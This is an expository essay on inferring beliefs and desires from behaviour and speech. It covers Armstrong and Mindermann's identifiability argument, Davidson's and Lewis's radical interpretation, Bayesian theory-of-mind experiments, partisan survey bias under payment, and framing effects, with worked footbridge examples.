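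Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the three odd ones, and they support this by pointing to how much detail it would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account of a person would have to include the exact size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are rational. The argument also depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the sensible account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

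The argument from two minus signs is the more serious objection, and it doesn't depend on the conjecture. An observer who relies on simplicity alone can't tell whether the traveller would prefer a handrail or a push.

People can tell fairly well what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people can't have learned these from observation alone.

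### Charity and rationality

Philosophers had been trying to state assumptions of this kind for decades. The best known is the principle of charity. In Donald Davidson's version, interpreters try to find a speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by their own standards. They can still have reason to attribute a false belief because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, a mistake sometimes makes better sense of what a person does.

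In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis lists six principles that connect the physical facts to the facts about Karl's mind. He wants to know how the first settle the second, and isn't proposing a practical method.

The first is charity. In the version Lewis prefers, Karl and the interpreter should have roughly the same way of learning from evidence and roughly the same basic values, so that Karl believes what the interpreter would have believed on Karl's evidence. This allows for Karl's history, whereas a cruder version would simply give him the interpreter's own beliefs and desires. If Karl has crossed the bridge safely every day for years, he probably trusts it, even if the interpreter has just read an engineer's report condemning it. Knowing what an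 agent has seen can also help where choices can't, as with the two travellers whose state-dependent utilities hid the difference between 0.8 and 0.95. If a traveller has just watched an inspector approve the planks, 0.95 is the more charitable guess.

Lewis's second principle, rationalization, requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for his behaviour. What he does at a given moment should have the highest expected utility of his options, or tie for it. This requirement alone excludes the anti-rational agent but not the other two. An agent that wants only to do exactly what it does always maximises utility, and for an agent that wants nothing, every act ties for best. Charity excludes both, because the interpreter has ordinary desires and expects Karl to have them too.

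The remaining principles mostly concern language:

- Truthfulness makes Karl part of a community whose members try to say what is true and expect the same of each other.
- Generativity requires the meanings of his sentences to follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
- Manifestation makes him normally disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a reason for secrecy or deception.
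- The triangle principle requires his beliefs to be the same whether he expresses them in his language or the interpreter expresses them in another.

Lewis favours working out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating his speech as just one part of his behaviour, and then working out what his words mean. Davidson, in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), has the interpreter work out meanings and beliefs together.

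Charity can mislead when the interpreter is wrong or Karl is unusual. Lewis accepts that Karl's upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel, or failed to teach him to beware of hasty generalisation, so he wants interpreters to apply the principle loosely. A charitable observer at the poker table would probably assume that Alice wants the money and judges the odds as most players would. On the night she wants Bob to win, that observer would get both her desire and her belief wrong. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, rejects charity as a requirement on interpretation. He argues that if attributing beliefs were charitable by nature, the traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not arise, which he considers absurd.

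Rationalization is hard to apply to people whose desires conflict. Lewis mentions a compulsive thief, for whom there may be no perfectly fitting set of beliefs and desires, only several equally good compromises. In a postscript to *Radical Interpretation*, he also allows that a mental state might fail to play its usual role at all, so long as such failures are rare.

Lewis denied that two very different accounts of Karl's beliefs and desires could both fit all the constraints perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, the proof would show only that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints. This makes his view hard to refute and means that satisfying his six principles doesn't guarantee that an interpretation is the only correct one.

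Dennett's intentional stance is simpler. The observer treats something as rational, then works out what it ought to believe given what it could have perceived, and what it ought to want given its needs or purpose. A person playing chess against a computer can do this without knowing anything about the program. They assume that it "wants" to win and "knows" where the pieces are, so they expect a strong reply to a weak move.

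The test of the intentional stance is whether its predictions succeed, and for everyday purposes that is often enough. But all of Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations predict the same behaviour, so we can't use predictive success to choose between them. We rule out the anti-rational chess player by deciding at the start to treat the computer as rational. That decision can also mislead us. If a bug makes the program give away its queen, an opponent who assumes the move is part of a clever plan will think the program has seen a threat that isn't there. In such cases, Dennett recommends thinking about how the program was built instead of about its reasons.

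### Weighing the explanations

An observer doesn't have to settle on one explanation. Bayes' rule can assign a probability to each combination of belief and desire:

P(belief, desire | acts) ∝ P(acts | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The last term is the prior, or how likely the observer thought that combination of belief and desire was before seeing the agent act. The term before it is the probability that an agent with that belief and desire would act this way. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for every combination and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

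Computing the probability of an act requires a choice rule. If agents never made mistakes, a single odd act could rule out the correct explanation for good, so most models add some noise. A common rule, known as softmax, gives each act a probability that rises with its expected utility:

P(A) ∝ exp(β × EU(A))

When β is 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it takes the best option more and more reliably.

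Suppose an observer watches the bridge from a distance. The traveller's degree of belief that the bridge is safe is either 0.8 or 0.95, and the observer can't see whether the traveller is carrying a child. As before, falling in has a utility of −90 for a traveller alone and −990 for one with a child. The four combinations of belief and utility start out equally likely, and β is 0.2. The observer then sees the traveller go round.

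| Degree of belief that the bridge is safe | Carrying a child | EU of crossing | Probability of going round | Probability of this combination afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | no | −10 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | no | 5 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | yes | −190 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | yes | −40 | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The observer is now about 60% sure that the traveller's degree of belief is 0.8, up from 50%. This would rise to 77% if the observer learned that there was no child, and fall back to 50% if the observer learned that there was one, because almost anyone with a child would go round whatever they believed. So how much the observer can learn about the traveller's beliefs from the detour depends on what the observer thinks the traveller wants.

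Armstrong and Mindermann's result still holds when the observer uses Bayes' rule. If two explanations give every act the same probability, the ratio between the explanations' own probabilities never changes. An anti-rational agent with reversed desires therefore stays as likely, relative to the corresponding rational agent, as it was at the start. In practice, researchers exclude such agents from the prior. Both this exclusion and the choice rule are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

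### The food trucks

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested whether people reason about each other in roughly this way. They call their model a Bayesian theory of mind.

In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, then goes back to the Korean truck.

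Most people who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, even though it never appears. If Korean food were his favourite, he would have stopped at the first truck. Walking takes effort, so going on makes sense only if he thought something better might be in the far spot. Since he turned down the Lebanese truck, the truck he hoped for must have been the Mexican one.

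The model follows the same reasoning through what the student sees and how it changes his mind:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | act) ∝ P(act | later belief, desires) × P(later belief | percept, earlier belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(earlier belief, desires, situation)

In the model, the agent sees everything in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, loses a little utility with each step, and chooses actions by softmax. Baker and colleagues set the softmax parameter β to the value that best fitted people's answers.

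In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations that differed in the agent's starting point and path, the trucks present and the positions of the buildings. For each animation, they rated on a seven-point scale how much the agent liked each truck and how strongly it had believed at the start that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

The second experiment, with 176 people, hid the food from the participants instead. They knew that the agent was looking for one of three carts and preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian. The Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. From the agent's path alone, participants judged how likely each of the six possible arrangements of the carts was. In one case, the agent could see the north spot from the start, went to look at the west spot, then returned north to eat. Participants overwhelmingly put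 the Burmese cart in the north, the Afghan cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east. The agent had apparently hoped for something better than Burmese food and found the Afghan cart closed. If the Colombian cart had been in the west, the agent would have gone on to look for the Afghan cart in the east.

Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler ones. One assumed that the agent always knew where everything was, and another assumed that walking took no effort. The third did not represent the agent's mind and predicted people's ratings from movement, such as whether the agent was heading towards a truck. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings for individual scenarios, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

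| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing either false beliefs or the effort of walking from the model ruined its predictions about belief and worsened its predictions about desire, as one would expect if people work out beliefs and desires together.

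The movement model is a stronger alternative than the other two because it predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did. The evidence favouring the full model therefore comes from the desire ratings and the second experiment. The movement model also needed 10 fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second, while the full model used the same principles in both.

Some of the full model's success comes from predicting differences between types of scenario rather than between individual scenarios. The scenarios fell into seven types, such as going straight to the nearest truck or checking the far spot and coming back. When Baker and colleagues averaged the ratings within each type, the correlations rose to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs. Once they controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios added nothing for desires but helped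 somewhat with beliefs.

The experiments also provide little evidence about how people interpret irrational behaviour, because the analysis excluded five of the 78 scenarios as inconsistent with a rational agent. The agent was a triangle on a screen, so nobody could check whether people's answers were right. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may plan well when walking to lunch, so assuming rationality gives accurate results there, but that observers may make the same assumption in areas where people plan badly.

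### Mistaking bad planning for false belief

A traveller who always picks the option with the least bad worst case goes round even when 0.999 confident in the bridge. An observer who knows the traveller's utilities but assumes that the traveller maximises expected utility will wrongly conclude that the traveller's degree of belief is at most 0.9. The observer is right about what the traveller did and wants, so this error comes entirely from assuming the wrong choice rule.

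Ordinary weaknesses can cause the same error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models agents that can have false beliefs and give in to temptation. It represents temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1 / (1 + kd) of its full value. Such an agent might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but when the thirtieth day comes, take the $100 rather than wait one more day for $110.

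Evans and colleagues imagine a diner who would rather eat at a vegetarian café than a doughnut shop. The shortest route to the café passes the doughnut shop. A naive diner doesn't foresee the temptation, takes that route and ends up eating doughnuts. A sophisticated diner foresees the temptation and takes a longer route, past a noodle shop.

Now suppose the noodle shop is closed. The long route could mean that the diner is avoiding doughnuts, or that they wanted noodles and wrongly believed the shop was open. An observer whose model leaves out temptation can explain the detour only by random error or by a false belief like the one about the noodle shop. If the diner knew the shop was closed and was avoiding doughnuts, the observer will attribute to them a belief they never had.

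Evans and colleagues asked people to explain routes like these. Participants who knew that the diner had accurate information, and had seen the diner choose the café twice before, rated avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the long route. Another group saw the same walk without this background and explained it in their own words. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model also ranked these explanations higher. One participant wrote that the diner was heading for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café.

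In a third experiment, the diner went to the doughnut shop on two days and took the long route to the café on another. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café, while a version that did not account for temptation favoured the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues report that 54% of their 50 participants thought the diner preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is too close to an even split to show that people generally reason as the model does.

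Other researchers deliberately attribute the agent's mistakes to its beliefs. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) assume that an animal acts almost optimally according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong. They then search for the model, rewards and costs that make the animal's behaviour most likely.

Wu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated animal foraging at two boxes. Food appears and disappears in each box at random, and the box's colour is an unreliable clue to whether it contains food. The animal can wait, walk to another spot or press a button to open a box, and walking and pressing each carry a penalty. The researchers gave the animal some false assumptions. For instance, food appeared in the first box at a rate of 0.15 per time step, but the animal assumed a rate of 0.2. After 5,000 time steps, the method approximately recovered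 the animal's assumptions and the penalties, and could estimate how confident the animal was at each moment that a box contained food.

The recovered settings were not exact, and Wu and colleagues note that an error in how much food the animal expects can be offset by a higher penalty for pressing the button. An animal that expects a lot of food but finds the button tiresome may press it about as often as one that expects less food and finds the button less tiresome. When they built a second simulated animal from the recovered settings, it divided its time and actions in much the same way as the first, so two animals can behave alike in this way without having the same beliefs.

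The simulated animal also planned almost optimally, because Wu and colleagues had programmed it to. The test therefore shows that the method works when its main assumption is true. A real animal might know exactly how often food appears but forget to check the boxes, or plan only a step or two ahead. The method would have to attribute the animal's missed meals to false beliefs about the boxes or an exaggerated dislike of pressing buttons.

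Some evidence from real animals suggests that errors can come from a wrong picture of the world. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) studied monkeys that used a brain-machine interface, a device that turns brain activity into movement. They found that about 65% of the monkeys' movement errors came from a mismatch between how the device worked and the monkeys' internal models of it. They estimated those models from recordings of the monkeys' brain activity, which an observer of behaviour alone would not have.

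## Statements as actions

Suppose a passer-by asks a traveller who has stopped at a footbridge whether the bridge is safe. The traveller can answer "safe", answer "not safe" or say nothing, and this is a choice just as crossing or going round is. The payoffs are different because giving a wrong answer does not itself make anyone fall in the river.

Let a true statement be worth 1 to the traveller, a false one −1 and silence 0. If p is the traveller's degree of belief that the bridge is safe, then

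EU(say "safe") = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

EU(say "not safe") = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

EU(say nothing) = 0

When p is 0.8, saying "safe" has an expected utility of 0.6 and saying "not safe" has an expected utility of −0.6, so the traveller says "safe". Crossing still has an expected utility of −10, so the traveller takes the long path. The same belief state explains both acts, though the passer-by may suspect a lie or a change of mind. Saying "safe" is the best choice whenever p is above 0.5, while crossing is best only when p is above 0.9, because a fall is much worse than a mistaken remark.

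An observer who knows both sets of payoffs can learn more from the statement and the choice together than from either alone. The observer can infer from the word "safe" that p is above 0.5, and from the detour that it is below 0.9. To distinguish 0.6 from 0.85, the observer would have to ask for a number and reward accuracy, as scoring rules do. A traveller can also say "not safe" and still cross, as one whose p is 0.45 will do if a fire on the long path makes going round worth −50.

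### What else moves a statement

A single act can have several descriptions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, someone who flips a switch also turns on a light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler outside. Similarly, a traveller who calls a bridge safe may also be contradicting a host or helping a rival. These effects change the utility of speaking if the traveller cares about them. This table shows the traveller's expected utilities, with a degree of belief of 0.8 throughout.

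| Situation | "Safe" | "Not safe" | Silence | What the traveller does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passer-by is curious | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | says "safe" |
| The host has just called the bridge dangerous, and contradicting him costs 1 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0 | says nothing |
| The traveller's party opposed building the bridge, and criticising it is worth 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0 | says "not safe" |
| A warning would send a rival the long way round, which is worth 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 0 | says "not safe" |
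| The traveller is the official inspector, and a false statement costs 9 | −1 | −7 | 0 | says nothing |
| The inspector has to answer one way or the other | −1 | −7 | not allowed | says "safe" |

Politeness, loyalty and deceit each change what the traveller says without changing what they believe. An observer who doesn't know about the party or the rival can't tell these warnings from an honest warning by someone whose credence is 0.3.

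The inspector needs to be more confident before speaking than someone in casual conversation does. If a true statement gains 1 and a false one loses L, saying "safe" is better than silence only when p is above L / (1 + L). This threshold is 0.5 in casual conversation and 0.9 for the inspector, who will stay silent when p is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the inspector has to answer, the threshold returns to 0.5 for any L, because wrongly saying "safe" and wrongly saying "unsafe" both lose L. A forced answer therefore indicates much less confidence than a voluntary one from the same person.

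The listener's plans can also raise the standard for saying "safe". Suppose a friend will cross only if the traveller says "safe", and the traveller cares about the friend's fate as much as their own. Saying "safe" now has a utility of 1 + 10 if the bridge holds and −1 − 90 if it doesn't. If the traveller is 0.8 confident that the bridge will hold, the expected utility is 8.8 − 18.2 = −9.4. The traveller therefore won't tell this friend that the bridge is safe, even though they told a curious passer-by that it was.

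A question's wording matters because different wordings can ask about different propositions. A traveller who assigns a probability of 0.8 to the bridge being safe can honestly answer "yes" to both "Is the bridge safe?" and "Could the bridge collapse?" A pollster who asked only one of these questions might report that the traveller trusts the bridge or is afraid of it, depending on which one they asked.

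In Stokhof's *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, the link between what people say and what they do gives the perennial liar away. A single mismatch isn't enough to identify a liar. On an ordinary day, an honest traveller whose degree of belief that the bridge is safe is 0.8 says "safe" but goes round, and so does a liar whose degree of belief is only 0.3. Their choices differ when there is a fire on the long path. Going round then has an expected utility of −50 for both, while crossing has an expected utility of −10 for the honest traveller and −60 for the liar, so only the honest one crosses.

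### Working out meanings and beliefs together

So far the observer has known what the traveller's words mean. Now suppose a villager looks at the bridge and says "gavo", a word the observer has never heard. If "gavo" means that the bridge is sound, the villager thinks it is sound, but if it means that the bridge is rotten, he thinks it is rotten. The observer could work out the word's meaning from the villager's belief, or his belief from the meaning, but knows neither.

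In *Belief and the basis of meaning*, Donald Davidson starts from the attitude of holding a sentence true, which an interpreter may be able to recognise before knowing what the sentence means. A speaker holds a sentence true because of what he takes the words to mean and what he believes about the world, so the interpreter has to work out both. The interpreter also has to decide whether the speaker is sincere, because someone who is lying or being polite may not hold the sentence true.

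Davidson worked on decision theory early in his career and used it as a model for his theory of interpretation. Ramsey separated belief from preference by measuring utilities first. Davidson's interpreter similarly holds belief fixed to find meaning, assuming by the principle of charity that speakers are mostly right about what is in plain view.

Suppose the villagers say "gavo" about bridges and ladders that the interpreter can see are sound, and deny that the word applies to rotten ones. The word probably means something like "sound". If a villager then says "gavo" about a bridge that has rotted underneath, where he can't see the damage, the interpreter can reasonably infer that he falsely believes the bridge is sound. The interpreter may have to revise this later if the villagers also say "gavo" about freshly painted bridges that they know are rotten, because the word may mean "looks sound".

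The structure of a language limits how far an interpreter can adjust the meanings of words to save a guess about what the speaker believes. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that Davidson wanted a theory of meaning to start with a finite set of axioms for the words and derive the meaning of every sentence from them. The meaning an interpreter gives "gavo" in a remark about a bridge must therefore also make sense in remarks about ladders, chairs and ice.

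Speakers of the same language can face the problem too. Bennett, in *Davidson Review*, discusses someone who uses "connive" to mean "conspire". If this person says that two ministers connived in a fraud, a listener who takes the word in its older sense will think he believes they ignored a fraud by others, while a listener who spots the mistake will think he believes they planned it together. Both listeners assume he is sincere, but they attribute different beliefs to him because they take the word differently.

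### Acting on something without believing it

A lawyer may tell a court that her client is innocent while privately thinking he is guilty. Some philosophers would say that she accepts his innocence but doesn't believe in it. L. Jonathan Cohen developed this distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). *Trust and the doxastic family* (Engel, 2012) quotes Cohen's definition of accepting that p as having or adopting "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p". Someone who follows this policy uses p as a premise in a particular context, whether or not p feels true to them.

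Cohen describes belief as feeling that something is true, and says that people can't simply choose to feel this way, though they can choose what to accept. They can also accept different things in different settings. For example, a lawyer can treat her client's innocence as a premise in court and privately tell him to prepare for prison.

Cohen also asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members believe or what they accept. Engel discusses a related example from Keith Lehrer, in which a racist juror believes that a black defendant is guilty but accepts that he is innocent. Lehrer uses "acceptance" differently from Cohen, to mean what comes from evaluating one's beliefs in order to reach the truth, regardless of practical convenience. The juror's acceptance is therefore his own considered judgement of the evidence, while the lawyer's mainly reflects her job.

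Acceptance can mislead an observer even when someone's words and actions agree. Suppose a mountain guide has a degree of belief of 0.95 that the bridge is safe, but her employer tells guides to treat every uninspected bridge as unsafe. At work, she says "It isn't safe" and leads her group round it, but on her day off she crosses it. An observer who saw her only at work and used the traveller's payoffs would infer from her statement that her degree of belief was below 0.5, and the detour would seem to confirm it.

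Philosophers disagree about whether acceptance is a separate state of mind from belief. In *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting* (1998), Engel treats it as a practical attitude that depends on context and has a role in deliberation. In his 2012 paper, he classes it as a kind of belief, at the top of a scale that begins with vague feelings of conviction. He also argues that accepting something for practical purposes depends on beliefs the person already has. Michael Bratman gives the example of someone who plans a house on the assumption that it will cost, say, $1,000,000. Engel replies that the planner arrives at this assumption by estimating how likely various costs are.

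In *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, Paglieri argues that Bratman's notion of acceptance reduces to a combination of simpler elements and is useful only as shorthand. On this view, the guide might have a degree of belief of 0.95 and a strong preference for keeping her job. The lawyer seems harder to describe this way, because she also reasons as if her client were innocent, for example by asking who else had a key to the building. But wanting to win the case would also give her a reason to ask that. On either account, what she says in court is weak evidence of what she believes.

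### Paying partisans for correct answers

Party loyalty seems to affect answers to political surveys. In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, the American National Election Study asked people how unemployment compared with 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%. The political scientist Larry Bartels found that over 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Many scholars concluded from gaps like this that partisans disagree even about facts. But some of the Democrats may have known, or been able to work out, that unemployment had fallen, and preferred an answer that made Reagan look bad.

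Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested this by paying some survey respondents for correct answers. They added five questions about the economy, on topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of gas, to each of two nationally representative online surveys during George W. Bush's presidency. Time limits made it harder to look up the answers. In 2004, 618 people completed the survey, and a random group of them earned $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, 1,511 people completed it. One group earned $2 for each correct answer, and another, unpaid group saw a message asking them to be as accurate as they could.

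An error was congenial if it suited the respondent's party. For most questions, this meant Republicans made the economy under Bush sound better than it was and Democrats made it sound worse. Prior and colleagues measured partisan bias as the percentage of congenial errors minus the percentage of uncongenial ones. They left out independents and a random half of the 2008 participants whose questions mentioned Bush.

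| Group | Congenial errors | Correct answers | Uncongenial errors | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive, both surveys | 39.6% | 32.3% | 28.1% | 11.5 points |
| Payment, both surveys | 34.8% | 36.5% | 28.7% | 6.1 points |
| No incentive, 2008 | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% | 9.9 points |
| Payment, 2008 | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 3.8 points |
| Request for accuracy, 2008 | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% | 3.4 points |

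Payment reduced partisan bias by almost half across the two surveys, and in 2008 asking for accurate answers without paying for them reduced it about as much. The exact sizes are uncertain, since payment reduced bias by 5.4 points overall (standard error 2.6) and by 6.1 points in 2008 (standard error 3.8). Prior and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which test for an effect in only one direction. Neither 2008 reduction would be significant at the 5% level in the usual two-tailed test.

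Adding Bush's name to the questions seemed to increase partisan bias and roughly halve the effect of the incentives, though the evidence for both changes was weak. Among people who got no incentive, those who knew more about politics showed more partisan bias. This pattern disappeared among people who got one, which fits the idea that some well-informed partisans had been favouring their own side. Prior and colleagues conclude that many partisans treat factual questions as opinion questions. This is a milder form of Davidson's problem, because a Democrat who says that unemployment is high may mean that the president is doing a bad job.

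In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) ran two similar experiments with different questions, one as part of a large election survey in 2008 and the other with workers recruited online in 2012. According to Prior and colleagues, paying for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by slightly more than half. This figure isn't directly comparable with the table, because Bullock and colleagues compared the two parties' answers and dropped questions on which the parties hadn't differed to begin with.

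In their second experiment, Bullock and colleagues also paid some people for answering "don't know", and the gap shrank further. If a correct answer pays $1 and "don't know" pays 40 cents, someone who cares only about money should answer only when more than 40% sure. Bullock and colleagues conclude that Americans know little about politics but often recognise their own ignorance, so some partisans who gave opposite answers may have had no firm belief. Prior and colleagues offered no "don't know" option and encouraged people to guess, so some of the partisan bias they measured probably came from guesses.

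### Does payment reveal a belief?

A payment might also change an answer without revealing what the person believed before. Prior and colleagues accept that people may work out an answer on the spot. A Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate might reason that it must be high because a Republican is president. With money at stake, she might notice that this is a poor way to estimate unemployment and try another. She would then be reporting a belief she formed because of the payment, not one she had been hiding.

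The results of the request for accuracy support this objection. The request reduced congenial errors by 3.4 points, but it raised correct answers by only 0.2 points and uncongenial errors by 3.2. If people had mainly been concealing accurate information, correct answers should have risen more. Prior and colleagues suggest that people who try to be accurate can overcorrect for their loyalty. Payment raised correct answers by 4.2 points across both surveys, so concealed knowledge may explain more of its effect.

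People who want the money also have to guess which answer the researchers will count as correct. Someone who distrusts official statistics might give the official unemployment rate to earn $2 and still think the real rate is twice as high. Their answer would then reveal which rate they expect the researchers to accept, but not which rate they believe.

On the other hand, the partisan bias that remains after payment needn't be sincere, because $2 may not be enough to overcome loyalty. For example, a partisan might be 60% sure of an embarrassing answer and 40% sure of a flattering one, and value supporting the party at 50 cents. The embarrassing answer is then worth 0.6 × $2 = $1.20 and the flattering one 0.4 × $2 + $0.50 = $1.30, so the partisan still gives the flattering answer. At 70% and 30%, the values are $1.40 and $1.10, and the partisan switches to the embarrassing answer. The paid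 answers could therefore overstate or understate how much the parties really disagree.

*Partisan Bias in Surveys*, a 2019 review, distinguishes beliefs that people already hold from answers they construct during the survey and from cheerleading, where people believe one answer but give another to support their party. According to the review, the payment experiments have begun to address these possibilities, but much more work remains.

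Spending gives some evidence of what partisans believe without paying them for their answers. Prior and colleagues cite research by Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber, which found that after elections, supporters of the winning party become more optimistic about the economy and plan to spend more, and that consumption rises in areas where many of them live. Their optimism seems to be at least partly sincere, since it affects how they spend their own money. But Prior and colleagues point out that these are beliefs about the future, while their own questions were about existing conditions. A partisan could sincerely expect a boom and still give a loyal answer about the current unemployment rate.

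## Assenting to one sentence and doubting an equivalent one

Party loyalty can give people a reason to misstate what they believe. Someone who has no such reason, and wants only to be right, can still accept one sentence and doubt another that seems to say the same thing. Suppose a warden reads a traveller two sentences about a footbridge:

- If the bridge is safe, the inspector has signed the logbook.
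- If the inspector hasn't signed the logbook, the bridge isn't safe.

The second sentence is the contrapositive of the first, which means it swaps the two halves and negates both. The traveller accepts the first at once but isn't sure about the second.

Logicians treat "if A, then B" as ruling out only the case where A is true and B is false. Both sentences therefore rule out only the states in which the bridge is safe and the logbook is unsigned.

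| State | Traveller's degree of belief | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, signed | 0.90 | true | true |
| Safe, unsigned | 0.05 | false | false |
| Unsafe, signed | 0.04 | true | true |
| Unsafe, unsigned | 0.01 | true | true |

The sentences are true in the same three states, which have a total probability of 0.95. If a proposition is the set of states in which it is true, the two sentences express the same proposition, and nobody could believe it and doubt it at the same time.

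In everyday speech, people often seem to judge an "if" sentence by supposing that its first half is true and asking how likely the second half then is. Judged this way, the first sentence is about 0.95 likely (0.90 / 0.95) and the second about 0.17 (0.01 / 0.06), so a traveller could accept the first and doubt the second without making a mistake. The puzzle is about a traveller who uses "if" as logicians do and still hesitates over the second sentence.

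The same reasoning applies beyond contrapositives. If B is true in every state where A is true, an agent's degree of belief in B can't be lower than its degree of belief in A. The agent must therefore be logically omniscient, believing everything that follows from its beliefs. It must even be certain of every truth of logic and mathematics, since these are true in all states. Kipper and colleagues point out that Chip, who believes that the security code of his bank card is 107, would also have to believe that the code is the 28th prime number.

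Bets and bridge crossings can't reveal a difference between the traveller's attitudes to the two sentences either, if all that matters is the payoff in each state. A ticket worth $1 if the first sentence is true pays out in the same states as a $1 ticket on the second. A traveller who buys the first ticket for 95 cents and sells the second for 65 cents will lose 30 cents whatever happens.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz warns in *Logical omniscience* that we don't observe people's uncertainty about some necessary truths, because degrees of belief are part of a theory. We observe someone saying "I don't know the 12th digit of pi", complaining about their change after miscounting it, or making a stupid move at chess, and have to infer what belief state produced that behavior.

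### The disease problem

Choices can also shift between descriptions that are meant to be equivalent. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another 155 people read about the same disease, but with the programs described in terms of deaths. Under one program, 400 people would die. The other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

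| Description | People asked | Chose the sure program | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 152 | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | 155 | 22% | 78% |

If the two groups were alike, at least about half of these people would have picked the sure program under one description and the gamble under the other.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this as a shift in preference. People tend to avoid risks when outcomes seem like gains and to take risks when they seem like losses, and the wording influences how the outcomes seem. The word "saved" tends to make people compare the outcomes with 600 deaths, while "die" tends to make them compare the outcomes with 600 survivors. The two groups may have agreed about what the programs would do. Inferring their beliefs from their choices is still difficult, because the expected utility formula assigns a utility to each outcome regardless of how it is described.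 To apply the formula to these people, an observer would have to know which description they had read.

The two descriptions are equivalent only if "200 people will be saved" means that exactly 200 will be saved and the other 400 will die. A reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. On those readings the sure program is better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, so both majorities chose sensibly.

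David Mandel tested this objection in *Do framing effects reveal irrational choice?* (2014). He found that most people did read the numbers as minimums. When he specified "exactly", the difference in choices between the two descriptions disappeared, and when he specified "at least", it returned. But in *Framing effects are robust to linguistic disambiguation* (2016), Chick, Reyna and Corbin used instructions, examples and quizzes to teach people that saving 200 out of 600 means that 400 die, and those who understood this still chose differently under the two descriptions.

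Ambiguous wording probably explains part of the original result, but not all of it. The people who had learned the lesson and still switched hadn't overlooked the equivalence, but their preferences followed the wording anyway. The traveller with the logbook, by contrast, doesn't see that the two sentences are equivalent.

### Doubting what a sentence says

Robert Stalnaker identifies propositions with sets of states, so he can't say that the traveller believes one proposition and doubts another. He argues instead that the traveller is unsure which proposition the second sentence expresses.

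Some doubts are clearly about what words mean rather than about the world. Schwarz gives the example of walking around in a T-shirt, confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, and saying "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit." The two temperatures are the same, and he is unsure only which temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refers to. Similarly, someone who doesn't know the word "dodecahedron" might say that they don't know whether a dodecahedron has 12 faces.

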